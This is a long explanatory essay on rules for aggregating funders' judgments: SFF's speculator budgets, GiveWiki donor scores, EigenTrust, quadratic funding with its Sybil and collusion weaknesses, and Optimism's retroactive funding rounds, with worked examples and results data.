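SFF tells speculators that the best way to increase their budgets is to make grants the next round will value highly. That round usually comes within months, when most research projects have little to show, so the recommenders are largely judging promise. Nobody corrects the settlement later if a project fails or does unexpectedly well, and SFF generally does not track what grantees do after a grant. A speculator's record therefore shows how well that person predicts a panel, which is useful to a funder only to the extent that the panel is right.

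The formula also gives the largest rewards to grants that add the least money. If the round would have given Beta $200,000 anyway, Alice's $50,000 arrives sooner but leaves the total unchanged. If the round would have given nothing, her grant adds the full $50,000, but it probably settles at close to zero. A speculator who always backs obvious favorites can therefore build a large budget while doing little more than getting money to them sooner. Alice still adds something if the recommenders would not have considered Beta without her grant.

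At least four of the 2025 recommenders, including Soares and Mowshowitz, are also on SFF's public list of speculators. When the simulation calculates the value of a speculator's grant, it leaves out that person's own curves, so Alice cannot raise her budget by giving Beta a high value herself. She may still be able to argue for Beta in the meetings, and two speculators on the same panel could be generous to each other's grants. Leaving out her curve can also be unfair to her if she was the only recommender who understood Beta, because her curve was then the best evidence that the grant was good.

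A commenter on an early SFF announcement raised a more serious problem that arises if a grant's value cannot go below zero. Suppose a project would do more harm than good on average but has a 10% chance of looking far better than everything else in the round. If it does, its dollars set the top of the scale, the value of every other grant shrinks toward zero, and its backer collects nearly the whole settlement budget. If that budget is $2 million, a $50,000 grant has an expected settlement of about $200,000. Careful speculators who refuse the bet leave the whole payout to whoever takes it, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

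A speculator would take this bet only if they cared more about a bigger budget than about the harm. They could spend that budget only on other people's projects. Mowshowitz credits SFF with an unusually strong norm against gaming the system and with shutting out people who try. Such norms are probably easier to maintain among 40 selected people than in an open program.

### Luck and drift

Even honest speculators can gain or lose a lot by chance. Suppose all 40 are equally good and the panel approves each grant with a probability of one half. After four grants each, two or three speculators will have a perfect record. It takes about 100 grants to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, someone with a true success rate of 60% from someone at 50%. At $50,000 each, those grants would cost $5 million, ten times the average budget. The number of grants needed is probably higher, since grants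 in the same round face the same panel and are not independent tests.

Resizing budgets after every round compounds these differences. Suppose two speculators start with $400,000 and each spend half their budget before every round. The first shares the panel's views, so each dollar he grants settles at $2, while each dollar the second grants settles at 50 cents. After three rounds the first has $1.35 million and the second has about $169,000, even if the second's projects did more good. Speculators who share the panel's views would then have more influence over which applications reach the next panel.

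SFF is partly protected against this because the recommenders change from round to round and new speculators have joined. Its public page gives only typical and average budgets, so outsiders cannot tell how far the money has drifted. A funder could slow the drift by limiting how much one round can change a budget.

*Lightcone Commons* offers a milder version of the rule. Funders there can give invited "direct grantors" a budget for immediate grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project refills the grantor's budget. Under this rule, Alice would have recovered at most her $50,000 and finished with $200,000. A lucky grant could not increase her budget, but the budget would still shrink whenever the next round allocated less to a project than she had given it. Funders can also enlarge the budgets of grantors they think did well,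 and reimburse part of a grant that nearly qualified.

### Scoring donors on GiveWiki

GiveWiki, formerly AI Safety Impact Markets, tried to find good judges among people who were already giving away their own money. Its evaluators scored projects that had already produced something. GiveWiki then scored each donor by how early they gave, how much they gave and how well the project did. In its example, two projects with three donors each receive scores of 200 and 100. The donor who gave the most to the higher-scoring project ranks first, and the earliest donor to that project ranks second. Donors with high scores then had more influence over which new projects the site recommended.

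This tied the weights more closely to results than SFF's formula does, but the recommendations depended on results less directly. GiveWiki's *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* (2023) describes the projects' support scores as two hops removed from the evaluations, because the evaluations determined the donors' scores, which determined the projects' support. A project could rank highly without any evaluation of its own work. Counting the size of a donation as a sign of confidence also favored donors with more to give.

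By the end of 2023, GiveWiki had data on 220 donors and 88 projects, but only 36 donors had supplied their own records. Most of the other data came from public sources, which consist largely of grants by big funds. GiveWiki acknowledged that its top three projects (FAR AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center) ranked highest largely because of those funds. Small donors who used the rankings were therefore mostly seeing what professional grantmakers already liked. The leading projects' scores were also close together, with 22 projects between 186 and 213.

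More than 50 donors, with over $700,000 to give in total, wanted to follow GiveWiki's recommendations. Earlier, when the total was $614,000, GiveWiki had told experienced donors that registering their own donations might move some of that money to a better project, though probably less than 10%. GiveWiki seems to have published no recommendations since the 2023 giving season.

### Passing trust from person to person

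Track records are of little use for evaluating newcomers. Trust propagation gives people influence if someone trusted vouches for them. The best-known method, EigenTrust, was designed to reduce the number of fake files on file-sharing networks (Alexa, *Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2004). Each participant divides one unit of trust among the others. The algorithm repeatedly passes trust along these links, returning a fixed share at each step to seed participants chosen in advance, until the scores stop changing.

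Suppose a funder trusts only X, who divides trust equally between Y and Z. Y trusts only Z, and Z trusts only X. If 20% of the trust returns to X at each step, the scores satisfy:

- X = 0.2 + 0.8 × Z
- Y = 0.8 × 0.5 × X
- Z = 0.8 × (0.5 × X + Y)

The solution is about 47% for X, 19% for Y and 34% for Z. Z gets more weight than Y because both X and Y vouch for Z. The funder could use these numbers as shares of a budget, or to weight each person's opinions of projects.

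The choice of seeds largely determines how well this resists Sybil attacks. If Z creates seven fake accounts that trust Z, nothing changes, because no trust reaches them. But if the funder spreads the seed trust equally over all accounts, Z gets 40% without the fakes, while Z and the seven fakes together get 52%. *Transitive Trust for P2P Reputation Systems*, which promotes a rival method, criticizes EigenTrust for this weakness. Seeding only a few known people avoids this weakness, but then the funder's starting opinions strongly affect the result.

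Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development built a prototype that lets each reader choose their own seeds. In *EigenKarma*, each person's upvotes create a personal trust network, which is used to calculate the scores they see. Even a million upvotes from strangers would therefore have little effect on the scores shown to a reader who does not trust those strangers, even indirectly. The prototype does not seem to have been used to allocate any research money.

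Optimism, a blockchain network that pays for software its developers find useful, has used EigenTrust to distribute money. In 2025, its members voted on three formulas for distributing the money instead of voting on projects, as Carl describes in *Retro Funding S7*. Open Source Observer, which ran the calculation, gave seed trust to applications based on their transaction volume and to tools based on signs of popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub. It then passed trust from applications to developers to tools, and the tools received money in proportion to their scores. Alignment research has few comparable measures of use, so seed trust would probably have to come from people's opinions.

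Giving the links different weights noticeably improved the scores, according to Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8*, and some developers found them more credible than purely subjective ratings. But Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* described the return on the whole program as unclear, and the foundation sharply cut the next season's developer tools budget to 3.65 million of its OP tokens.

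## Quadratic funding: matching money by number of donors

Under most of the rules described so far, the funder or someone the funder trusts chooses the evaluators. Quadratic funding lets anyone take part by donating to the projects they like. The funder then adds matching money that depends on both how many people gave and how much. An ordinary one-for-one match adds $100 whether a project receives a single gift of $100 or a hundred gifts of $1. Quadratic funding adds nothing to the single gift and $9,900 to the hundred small ones.

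*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed quadratic funding for sponsors who want to pay for public goods but don't know which ones people need. A public good, such as free software or a published discovery, benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Each user would rather let others pay, so donations alone raise too little. Vitalik Buterin cofounded the blockchain network Ethereum, whose developers have been the main users of quadratic funding.

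### The formula

If cᵢ is the amount that donor i gives to a project, then:

- total funding = (Σ√cᵢ)², the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations
- match = (Σ√cᵢ)² − Σcᵢ, the total minus the donations themselves

The same $100 can therefore produce very different totals:

| Donations | Sum of square roots | Total | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 |
| 4 of $25 | 20 | $400 | $300 |
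| 25 of $4 | 50 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 100 of $1 | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

Multiplying out the square gives a match equal to the sum of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) over every pair of donors i and j. If 100 donors give $1 each, they form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2, for a match of $9,900. A project with only one donor has no pairs and gets no match. A project's total funding, donations plus match, doubles if every donor gives twice as much and quadruples if twice as many people give the same amount each.

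### Why selfish donors would give the right amount

Suppose donor i gets a benefit worth Vᵢ(F) dollars from a project that has F dollars in total. The project has the right amount of money when one more dollar would be worth one dollar to all the beneficiaries combined. With ordinary donations, each person stops giving when one more dollar is worth a dollar to them alone. If 100 people benefit equally, that dollar would still be worth $100 to the group.

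Quadratic funding corrects this by making each donor's dollar go further when others have given too. Writing S for the sum of the square roots, so that F = S²:

1. An extra dollar from donor i raises the project's funding by S/√cᵢ dollars.
2. The donor keeps giving until that increase is worth a dollar to them, which means Vᵢ′(F) × S/√cᵢ = 1, or Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/S. (Vᵢ′ is the value to donor i of the project's next dollar.)
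3. Adding this up over all donors gives ΣVᵢ′(F) = Σ√cᵢ/S = S/S = 1, which is the condition for the right amount.

Suppose 100 laboratories use the same free software, and each benefits by 2√F dollars when the software has F dollars of funding. Ordinary donations would stop at a total of $1, and a one-for-one match would raise that only to $4. Under quadratic funding, each laboratory gives $1, an extra cent from any of them brings in an extra dollar, and the software gets $10,000. Any further dollar would be worth less than a dollar to the 100 laboratories combined.

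This result assumes that donors decide independently, care only about their own benefit, and know how much the project is worth to them. It also assumes that each donor is one real person. Buterin and colleagues assume that wealth is already fairly distributed. Otherwise, the model would give rich people more say, because it measures benefits by what people would pay. They also assume that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. For a project that needs a minimum amount to start, they suggest letting donors withdraw until the project reaches that minimum.

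The funder must also pay whatever match the formula produces. If taxes on the donors funded the match, the donors would take that cost into account and the project might end up with too little money. An outside philanthropist avoids this problem but has a limited budget.

### Dividing a fixed pool

To keep within a budget, Buterin and colleagues multiply every match by the same fraction, α:

total funding = α(Σ√cᵢ)² + (1 − α)Σcᵢ

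The funder can choose α so that the matches add up to the pool. Suppose the pool is $2,700, one project has 100 donors who give $1 each, and another has ten donors who give $10 each. Their full matches would be $9,900 and $900, so α is 0.25 and the projects receive matches of $2,475 and $225.

Donors now stop giving sooner, when another dollar would still be worth about 1/α dollars (here $4) to all the beneficiaries together. The shortfall is about the same for every project with many donors, so the pool still goes to roughly the right projects, but all of them get too little.

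A fixed pool also makes the projects compete. If the first project finds another hundred donors of $1, its full match rises to $39,800 and α drops to 0.066. The second project's match falls from $225 to about $60, even though its supporters' opinions have not changed.

### One person with a hundred accounts

Anyone who can donate under several names can get matching money without other donors. If one person splits $100 equally among n false identities, the project's total before scaling is (n × √(100/n))² = n × $100. Ten identities turn the $100 into $1,000, and a hundred turn it into $10,000. If the project belongs to the attacker, they can keep the money, and with a fixed pool, their match reduces the other projects' matches.

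Scaling the match down makes this Sybil attack less profitable but does not stop it. With α at 0.1, an attacker who gives $1 from each of 20 identities spends $20 and gets back 0.1 × $400 + 0.9 × $20 = $58. Buterin and colleagues calculate a return of $40 and conclude that the attacker needs more than 1/α identities to profit, but they leave out the $18 of unmatched donations that their formula also returns. With that included, even two identities are profitable.

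*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) measured the same weakness in quadratic voting, where a person's votes equal the square root of the tokens they commit. It replayed past votes at five crypto organizations and calculated how much money an attacker would have needed to match the honest voters' power by splitting tokens among many wallets. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker would have needed $74,900 on average, about one four-thousandth of the cost if every token had counted as one vote. This assumes that no more honest voters would have turned out to stop the attack. The votes were on how to run the organizations, not on grants, but the square root creates the same incentive to split.

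Making false identities more expensive mostly deters small attackers. An attacker does best by donating as much from each identity as it cost to create. If identities cost $25, someone with $100 can create two and donate $25 from each, but only breaks even. Someone with $10,000 can create 200, donate $25 from each and receive (200 × √25)² = $1 million, if the matching pool is large enough.

### Swaps, bribes and mailing lists

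Real people can get much of the same gain by cooperating. Suppose two project leaders have $100 each to donate. If each funds only their own project, neither project gets a match. If each gives $50 to both projects, each project receives (√50 + √50)² = $200. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) found that such trades multiply each participant's power by √2 under quadratic voting, even in rounds like Optimism's, where voters cannot split their votes among many wallets. Quadratic funding squares the sum of the roots, so the multiplier becomes 2.

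Either leader could break the deal. If one splits the $100 as agreed and the other secretly gives all $100 to their own project, the cheater's project gets $291 and the honest partner's gets $50. In a single round, the temptation to cheat might prevent the deal. But *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) points out that on the crypto funding platform Gitcoin the same projects could enter every round, so partners could reward loyalty and punish cheating. In groups of more than two, the paper found, collusion can be profitable even if some members drop out. If ten leaders each split $100 evenly among all ten projects, each project would get $1,000. The gains shrink when the matching pool is too small to pay the full amounts.

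Buterin and colleagues are more optimistic about large groups. In their example, 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project at an α of 0.1 and share the proceeds, so each gets back about $10,000. A member who secretly gives nothing loses about $200 of the payout but saves the $1,000. If enough members reason this way, the scheme collapses. But a group whose members trust or can watch one another is less vulnerable to cheating. The groups with the closest ties are therefore the best at exploiting the rule, which is awkward because it is intended to strengthen communities.

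An organizer could also pay people to donate. With a full match, the organizer could give 100 people $1 each to donate and another $20 each to keep, spending $2,100 and collecting $10,000. Donations on a public blockchain are visible to everyone, so the organizer can check that people donated as agreed.

Projects can also win more matching money by mobilizing supporters, which is within the rules. If 20 specialists each give $50 to a technical project, its total before scaling is $20,000. If a popular newsletter persuades 500 readers to give $1 each, its total is $250,000, even though they gave half as much money. In the model, this is the right outcome because each reader's dollar reflects a real benefit. In practice, many people will give a dollar because a friend asked, and the formula treats those dollars the same way.

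### Discounting suspicious donations

The simplest defense is to check identities. The funder gives each donor a weight wᵢ of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail, and calculates the match from (Σwᵢ√cᵢ)². According to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), donors in Gitcoin's 24th numbered round (GG24) needed a score above 50 from the identity service Passport, or more than 15 of its "stamps". People collect stamps by linking accounts and providing other evidence that they are real. Donations also had to be worth more than $1. Identity checks don't prevent real people from colluding.

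Buterin later proposed pairwise-bounded matching, which reduces the match for any two donors who give a lot to the same projects. Let Tᵢⱼ be the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects that donors i and j both support, and let M be a constant that the funder chooses. The formula multiplies everything the pair adds to a match by M/(M + Tᵢⱼ), so the pair can never bring in more than 2M in total, however much they give.

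With M set at $1, ten accounts that each give $10 to one project keep an eleventh of their $900 match, or $82. A hundred donors of $1 each keep half of their $9,900 match. The discount cuts the match most for small groups that give large amounts. It fails against someone who gives $1 from each of a hundred accounts, because those accounts look exactly like a hundred small donors.

A funder can also discount donors who belong to the same group, such as employees of one company. The harshest version treats each group as one donor. If group g gives a total of C_g, the project receives (Σ√C_g)², summed over all groups. A project whose only donors are ten accounts in one group, giving $100 in total, then gets no match. A project with two groups of 50 people who each give $1 receives (√50 + √50)² = $200, instead of $10,000 without the discount.

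Gitcoin's version, called connection-oriented cluster matching (COCM), is gentler. It uses donation records to find donors with similar habits and gives more weight to agreement between people who usually support different projects. In GG24, Gitcoin's partner also looked for fraudulent accounts by hand, but removing them made no practical difference after COCM was applied.

The discount can hurt honest projects. Recon, a software company, ranked fifth in its GG24 round by donations and 13th by number of donors, but only 28th by matching money. When its cofounder asked why, the organizers replied that only nine of its donations, worth about $150, were eligible. Four of those came from people who had given to nothing else, and COCM heavily discounts such donors. Their donation records would look the same whether they were friends doing Recon a favor or engineers who knew one tool well and did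 not want to guess about the others.

Other defenses target bribery and fraud more directly. GG24's privacy round encrypted votes so that people who sold theirs could not prove to the buyer how they had voted. Buterin and colleagues also considered letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. If one opponent spent $100 against the project with 100 donors of $1, its total would fall from $10,000 to (100 − 10)² = $8,100. Donors could use this to punish projects they suspected of cheating, but also to attack projects they merely disliked.

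### Gitcoin's record

Gitcoin has used quadratic funding more than anyone else, mostly to pay for open-source software on Ethereum. It says it has distributed more than $60 million through its grants program (Gitcoin, 2026). The figures below come from Buterin's *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*, Gitcoin's *GG22 Results & Recap* and *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, and *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026), a history drafted with Claude and posted on Gitcoin's forum.

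| Round | Matching pool | Donations | Donors | Match per donated dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, 2019 | $25,000 | $13,000 | 200 | $1.92 |
| Round 6, 2020 | $175,000 | $227,847 | 1,526 | $0.77 |
| GG22, 2024 | $1.5 million | $294,972 | over 28,000 | $5.09 |
| GG24, 2025 (two software rounds) | $300,000 | $36,657 | 1,286 | $8.18 |

By GG24, donations had become mainly a way of voting on the funder's money. The average donor gave $28.50 and helped direct $233. A high ratio of matching money to donations attracts more people who want to manipulate the result, and it also gives each honest donor more influence.

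Gitcoin has often overridden the formula by capping each project's match. In its 12th round, no project could receive more than 2.5% of the pool. Ten of the 758 projects hit that limit, and the cap moved about $414,000 from them to the others, by a rough estimate in the forum history. In GG24's larger software round, ten projects hit a cap of $10,000 each, so they split half of the $200,000 pool equally. Two of them, Human Passport and DeVouch, received the same amount even though Human Passport had 604 donors and DeVouch had 29.

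The smaller GG24 software round offered $100,000 in matching for data tools and for standards that help different blockchains work together. Its organizers found that the money clustered around analytics and other visible tools. Gitcoin concluded that quadratic funding alone is "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure. This is the organizers' opinion, since they had no independent measure of each project's worth, but it is what one would expect when donors give to the projects they notice.

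Gitcoin has since moved away from the method. In April 2025 it announced that it was closing its software unit and grants platform, partly because it saw no realistic route to profitability, according to The Block's *Ethereum public goods funding protocol Gitcoin winding down its software division* (2025). Its GG24 grants program, which followed in October, offered about $1.8 million across six funding areas and used several methods. Matching in the two software rounds made up about a sixth of that money.

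Gitcoin began ending its grants program in the second quarter of 2026 (MathildaDV, 2026, *Gitcoin DAO*). It planned to replace its large rounds with monthly campaigns on narrower subjects, with partners contributing at least as much money as Gitcoin. *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed that organizers choose which projects could enter, and listed a selection committee and a council of experts among the options for running the campaigns. Either option would bring back the chosen evaluators that quadratic funding was supposed to make unnecessary.

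The organization then changed direction again. Its July 2026 update described a platform to help professionals who lose their jobs to AI find local work and support. The matching pool still held $10.2 million that month. By November, people on Gitcoin's forum were calling the new project Techne and discussing a pilot of "commitment pooling".

### Whether the rule suits research

Quadratic funding adds up what donors want, but a research funder usually needs to know what is true. The donors to a proposed experiment are rarely the people who will benefit most from it, and few people in either group can tell whether it will work. If project B from the earlier example had Z as its only donor, it would get no match, even if Z were the only person who understood it. The S-process gave B $50,000 on Z's opinion alone. COCM would give an even smaller match to a project whose few supporters all work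 in the same narrow field and donate to the same things.

The model also fails when donors want to help the world, because its results depend on donors being selfish. Suppose each of the 100 laboratories cared about the benefit to all 100 and ignored the cost to the funder. Each would give $10,000, and the formula would bring the software's total funding to $100 million, although at that level of funding it would be worth only $2 million to the laboratories combined. A fixed pool prevents this overspending, but projects with altruistic donors still gain at the expense of projects whose donors give only for their own use.

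The rule works better when researchers fund something they already use, such as a shared dataset or a software library. They know how much time it saves them, and the number of users is a reasonable guide to its value. The funder would still have to verify who the users are, and a tool that saves ten laboratories a year of work each might receive less matching money than one that saves a thousand laboratories an hour each.

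The closest trial in the AI safety community is Manifund's *EA Community Choice*, a $200,000 round in 2024 for projects that serve effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. An anonymous donor supplied the money. Community members each received $100 to $800 to give away, depending on their roles in the movement, and their choices determined how a quadratic match divided another $100,000. Manifund listed 340 participants. It suggested that participants reward projects for value they had already received. That value is much easier to judge than a research proposal, and it is close to the private benefit in the model.

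But participants could not keep the money, so their only reason to withhold it from one project was to give it to another. Someone who liked only one project had reason to give it the full $800, whether it had changed their career or only entertained them for an evening. The amounts therefore showed which projects people preferred, not how much they valued any of them. Participants could also fund projects they worked on if they disclosed it, which made it easy for project leaders to swap donations.

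Manifund's payment records, which appear to show the matching money, list $2,566 for 80,000 Hours, $1,672 for a community of Christian effective altruists, $96 for a project testing messages about the risks of AI, and $64 for an AI safety reading group. These differences probably depend a lot on how many participants had heard of each project. It is also hard to tell from a project's past value whether more money would help it, and $2,566 can hardly have mattered to 80,000 Hours.

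The round did persuade some people to evaluate projects carefully. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* describes how one participant and his partner spent a couple of evenings deciding where to send $600, and published notes on most of the projects. The partner had wanted to take part separately, but other people had already claimed all the money. Manifund offered to run a similar round for technical AI safety projects if a donor would support it, but it doesn't seem to have happened.

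## Retroactive funding: paying after the work is done

Retroactive funding extends the idea behind Manifund's round, rewarding projects for value already received, to a whole budget. People do the work at their own expense, and the funder pays them later according to how useful it proved. Optimism, the blockchain network that used EigenTrust to reward developers, ran six numbered rounds by the end of 2024 and another season in 2025. It changed the aggregation rule almost every time and published a lot of data on the results.

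Vitalik Buterin, who helped propose quadratic funding, also helped design this scheme in 2021. The P2P Foundation's *Retroactive Public Goods Funding* reprints his premise that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". He conceded that people would still disagree about the past but expected an ordinary vote to produce reasonably good judgments. He left prediction to investors, who could back projects early and share in any later reward.

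Suppose project B from the earlier example has finished, and 30 laboratories now use its dataset. X, Y and Z can all check that number, so they no longer have to guess whether B will succeed. But they can't observe what would have happened without B. X thinks the laboratories would have managed with an older dataset, while Z thinks they would have abandoned their studies. Y agrees with Z but doesn't much care about the studies. Even if all three agreed that B had done more good than A, they would still have to decide how much to pay each project. Waiting removes one large source of error, but the funder still needs an aggregation rule.

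### Round 3: an amount for every project

Optimism gives one vote each to selected community members, called badgeholders. In the second funding round, badgeholders proposed an amount for each project, and Optimism paid according to the average. It used the median instead in the third round, which was held in late 2023 and had a pool of 30 million OP tokens. Each badgeholder could allocate up to 30 million OP, with at most 5 million to any one project, and could also vote zero or skip a project. A project qualified if it had at least 17 votes and a median above 1,500 OP. Optimism then scaled the medians to fit the pool.

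*Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (Cervone, 2024) reports that the badgeholders cast 21,813 votes on 643 projects, 142 of which failed to qualify. (Carl Cervone is a cofounder of Open Source Observer, which analyzed the rounds and also received money from them.) The average badgeholder voted on about 200 projects. According to Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024), the median badgeholder spent 16 hours on the whole round. That works out to less than five minutes per project. Badgeholders described feeling overwhelmed, and some called the approach "spray and pray".

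A project in the top 1% received about 300,000 OP, and the median project received 45,000. Optimism thought this gap was too small to reflect the differences in impact. Small teams also received much more per person. Protocol Guild, which supports developers of Ethereum's core software, received the most, 660,000 OP, but that was about 6,000 for each of its 100 or so contributors. The 112 people who applied as individuals averaged 15,000.

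The top fifth of projects by fee revenue for Optimism received only 5% of the rewards. Nearly all of the top 30 recipients had built things for Ethereum in general. Voters disagreed about what the money was for, so it isn't clear that they misjudged anything. Optimism had told them to match each project's profit to its impact, but many saw the program as support for public goods, and some objected to rewarding companies with venture capital. Cervone counted 33 projects with several votes at both extremes. Immunefi, which runs rewards for finding security flaws, got six votes of zero and seven of at least 500,000 OP, though those voters could have agreed on everything it had done.

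### What a median ignores

The median is the middle vote when all the votes are in order. Suppose nine voters give a project 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 90,000 OP. The average and the median are both 50,000. If the most generous voter switches to 5 million, the average rises to about 596,000 but the median stays at 50,000. One badgeholder liked the median because a group would need many more members to change the result than with an average. Using the median also meant that a specialist project didn't lose money when non-specialists skipped it.

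But a median also doesn't reflect how strongly well-informed voters feel. Suppose three of the nine voters know a project is vital and give it 500,000 OP, while the other six give it 20,000, the amount they give any project they have heard of. The median is 20,000, the same as for a trivial project to which all nine give 20,000. The average for the vital project is 180,000.

Something like this happened in round 3, where nearly a third of the votes were between 1,500 and 25,000 OP. The project Modular Crypto received 50 votes, 18 of them above 25,000, but the 31 small votes and one zero kept its median low. A small vote could help an obscure project reach 17 votes, but it could also reduce the payment to a popular one, so a badgeholder who mildly liked a popular project would have helped it more by not voting on it.

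Single votes sometimes had a large effect on a project's median too. Immunefi had 52 votes and a median of 130,000 OP, and Cervone calculated that with one fewer zero its median would have been 165,000. The two middle votes must therefore have been 95,000 and 165,000, so any vote of 95,000 or less in place of that zero would have lowered the median just as much. Most projects had no such gap in the middle of their votes, so each zero cost a project only about 2,000 OP on average.

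### Round 4: votes on metrics

In mid-2024, Optimism stopped having badgeholders vote on individual projects. Round 4 covered only applications running on its network and related networks. Open Source Observer scored 230 of them on 16 metrics, such as the transaction fees they generated and the number of new users they brought in, and 108 badgeholders voted on how much each metric should count. Cervone found in *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)* that the typical ballot used five metrics. Transaction fees received the most weight, about 31% across both versions of the metric.

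This produced a very uneven distribution. The top fifth of applicants received around 70% of the 10 million OP. The top projects hit a cap of 500,000 OP, while the median project got 13,000. Badgeholders preferred the new method. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that 71% of badgeholders surveyed said it measured impact more accurately than reviewing projects, and that voting took an average of two hours. The badgeholders rated their satisfaction with the results at 4.8 out of 7. Of the recipients surveyed, 60% were satisfied and 40% had expected more.

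Voters now disagreed about metrics rather than projects. About a quarter of them put nearly half their weight on transaction fees. If everyone had voted like this group, a project in the top 10% would have received 16 times as much as the median project. Another fifth or so favored logarithmic versions of the metrics, which shrink large differences. If everyone had voted like them, the ratio would have been six. The actual ratio was nine. Some voters probably didn't know they were choosing between these outcomes. In Optimism's example of a logarithmic metric, a project with 1,000 transactions gets half as much as one with 10,000, and discussions late in the voting showed that many people had not understood this.

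Badgeholders could also see how each project scored on each metric. Some pointed out that a voter could choose whichever metrics would earn a favorite project the most money, which would turn the vote on metrics back into a vote on projects.

### Rounds 5 and 6: experts and smaller ballots

Round 5 rewarded work on Ethereum's core software and on the software that runs Optimism's own network. Metrics would have missed much of the value of this work, so Optimism went back to votes on projects but gave each voter a single category of 20 to 30 projects. It also invited 27 outside experts. Of the 84 badgeholders who voted, 29 counted as experts because of their record on GitHub and 55 did not. Voters rated each project, chose a curve to convert the ratings into shares of the budget, and adjusted individual amounts if they wished. Payouts again depended on medians.

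| Round | What voters decided | OP tokens | Recipients | Top payout | Median payout | Top ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2023) | An amount for each project | 30 million | 501 | 663,000 | 45,000 | 15 |
| 4 (2024) | A weight for each metric | 10 million | 230 | 500,000 (cap) | 13,000 | 38 |
| 5 (2024) | Shares within one category | 8 million | 79 | 235,000 | 93,000 | 2.5 |

The lowest-ranked project in round 5 received 37,000 OP, a larger award than 70% of the projects in round 4 received. Using the median only partly explains this, because voters also spread the money widely. According to Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*, 80% of voters gave something to every project in their category, and only 26% gave any project more than an eighth of the category's budget.

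Experts spread their money less evenly. If they alone had voted, go-ethereum, the top project, would have received 146,000 more OP. Voters later complained that the best projects had received too little. When they compared the two sets of results, about 80% of those surveyed preferred the experts' version, according to a figure Cervone quoted from his notes.

However, expertise made the least difference in the research and development category, where experts voted much like everyone else. This category also had the most even payouts of the three, although Cervone had expected a few projects to stand far above the rest because breakthroughs are rare and valuable. He suspected that even experts had trouble telling the projects apart. This suggests that rewarding research soon after it ends may be difficult, although one category in one round is weak evidence.

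Round 6, which rewarded work on Optimism's governance, showed how much the voting form can matter. The default curve now gave most of the money to a voter's top few projects, and only 12% of voters funded every project in their category. The new default may not fully explain that low share, because the projects were different and voters may also have learned from the complaints about round 5.

In *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)*, Cervone (2024) used his own organization, Open Source Observer, as an example of what voters still got wrong. Its reports and analyses earned 88,000 OP, the most of any entry, while its data infrastructure, a much larger technical effort, earned 36,000. He concluded that voters reward the work they see. His complaint is more credible because his organization benefited from that tendency, but he also has an interest in promoting metrics as the alternative,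 since his organization builds them.

### 2025: votes on formulas

In the 2025 vote on formulas, the options for applications all started from four monthly measures: money held in the application, transactions, transaction fees and active users. For each measure, the formulas used three figures:

- adoption = this month's value
- growth = this month's value minus last month's, or zero if it fell
- retention = the smaller of the two months' values

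If one application falls from 1,000 users to 400 and another grows from none to 400, both score 400 for adoption. The first scores zero for growth and 400 for retention, while the second scores 400 for growth and zero for retention. The three formulas on the ballot weighted these scores differently, and badgeholders could approve as many formulas as they liked. Goldilocks, which favored retention, received 53 approvals. Superscale, which favored current size, received 36, and Acceleratooor, which favored growth, received 16.

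In the simulations Carl Cervone published for the vote, Aave and Aerodrome, two large financial applications, ranked in the top three under every formula. The choice of formula mattered more for lower-ranked projects. Optimism applied the winning formula every month, so developers knew during the season what would earn them money. In round 4, badgeholders had chosen the weights only after the period they were rewarding had ended. Announcing the formula early gives developers a clearer target, but it also gives them time to manipulate it.

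### Lobbying, splitting and inflated numbers

Applicants needed 17 votes in round 3, which led to a lot of lobbying. In a small, unrepresentative poll, badgeholders reported receiving more than 15 private messages each from applicants. Badgeholders could publish lists of suggested votes to save one another time, and could include their own projects. Optimism asked them to disclose when they did so, but found that a handful used the lists for self-promotion. Most of the 20 most-used lists included no clear reasons for the amounts they suggested.

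Experts usually work in the field they are judging, so excluding everyone with a connection would also exclude much of the expertise. In rounds 5 and 6, Optimism instead expected voters to skip projects in which they had a stake. Voters recorded 19 such conflicts among 2,926 votes in round 5 and 79 among 4,170 in round 6. These numbers depend on voters' honesty and would not include a vote for a friend's project.

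Applicants exaggerated too. They supplied their own figures in round 3, and many chose flattering ones that nobody could compare. One badgeholder complained that a project had listed the revenue already received but left out tokens it was due to receive a year later. Optimism also threw out 967 of the 1,594 applications for spam and other violations. It blamed this partly on timing, because the round opened soon after Optimism had given tokens to users, and such giveaways attract people looking for easy money.

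Flat payouts encouraged teams to split up their work. Many voters gave 1% or 2% to almost everything and hesitated to give anything more than 10%. Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* includes Cervone's rough estimate that a small project would end up with a median of 1% to 2% and a large one with 3% to 5%. A large team that entered five small projects could therefore collect 5% to 10%. Some teams seem to have noticed, although there may have been good reasons for them to apply separately:

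| Team | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol Guild | 663,000 OP | 223,000 OP |
| Nethermind | 248,000 OP | 438,000 OP for two entries |
| libp2p | 298,000 OP | 384,000 OP for four entries |
| Upnode | 62,000 OP | 285,000 OP for three entries |

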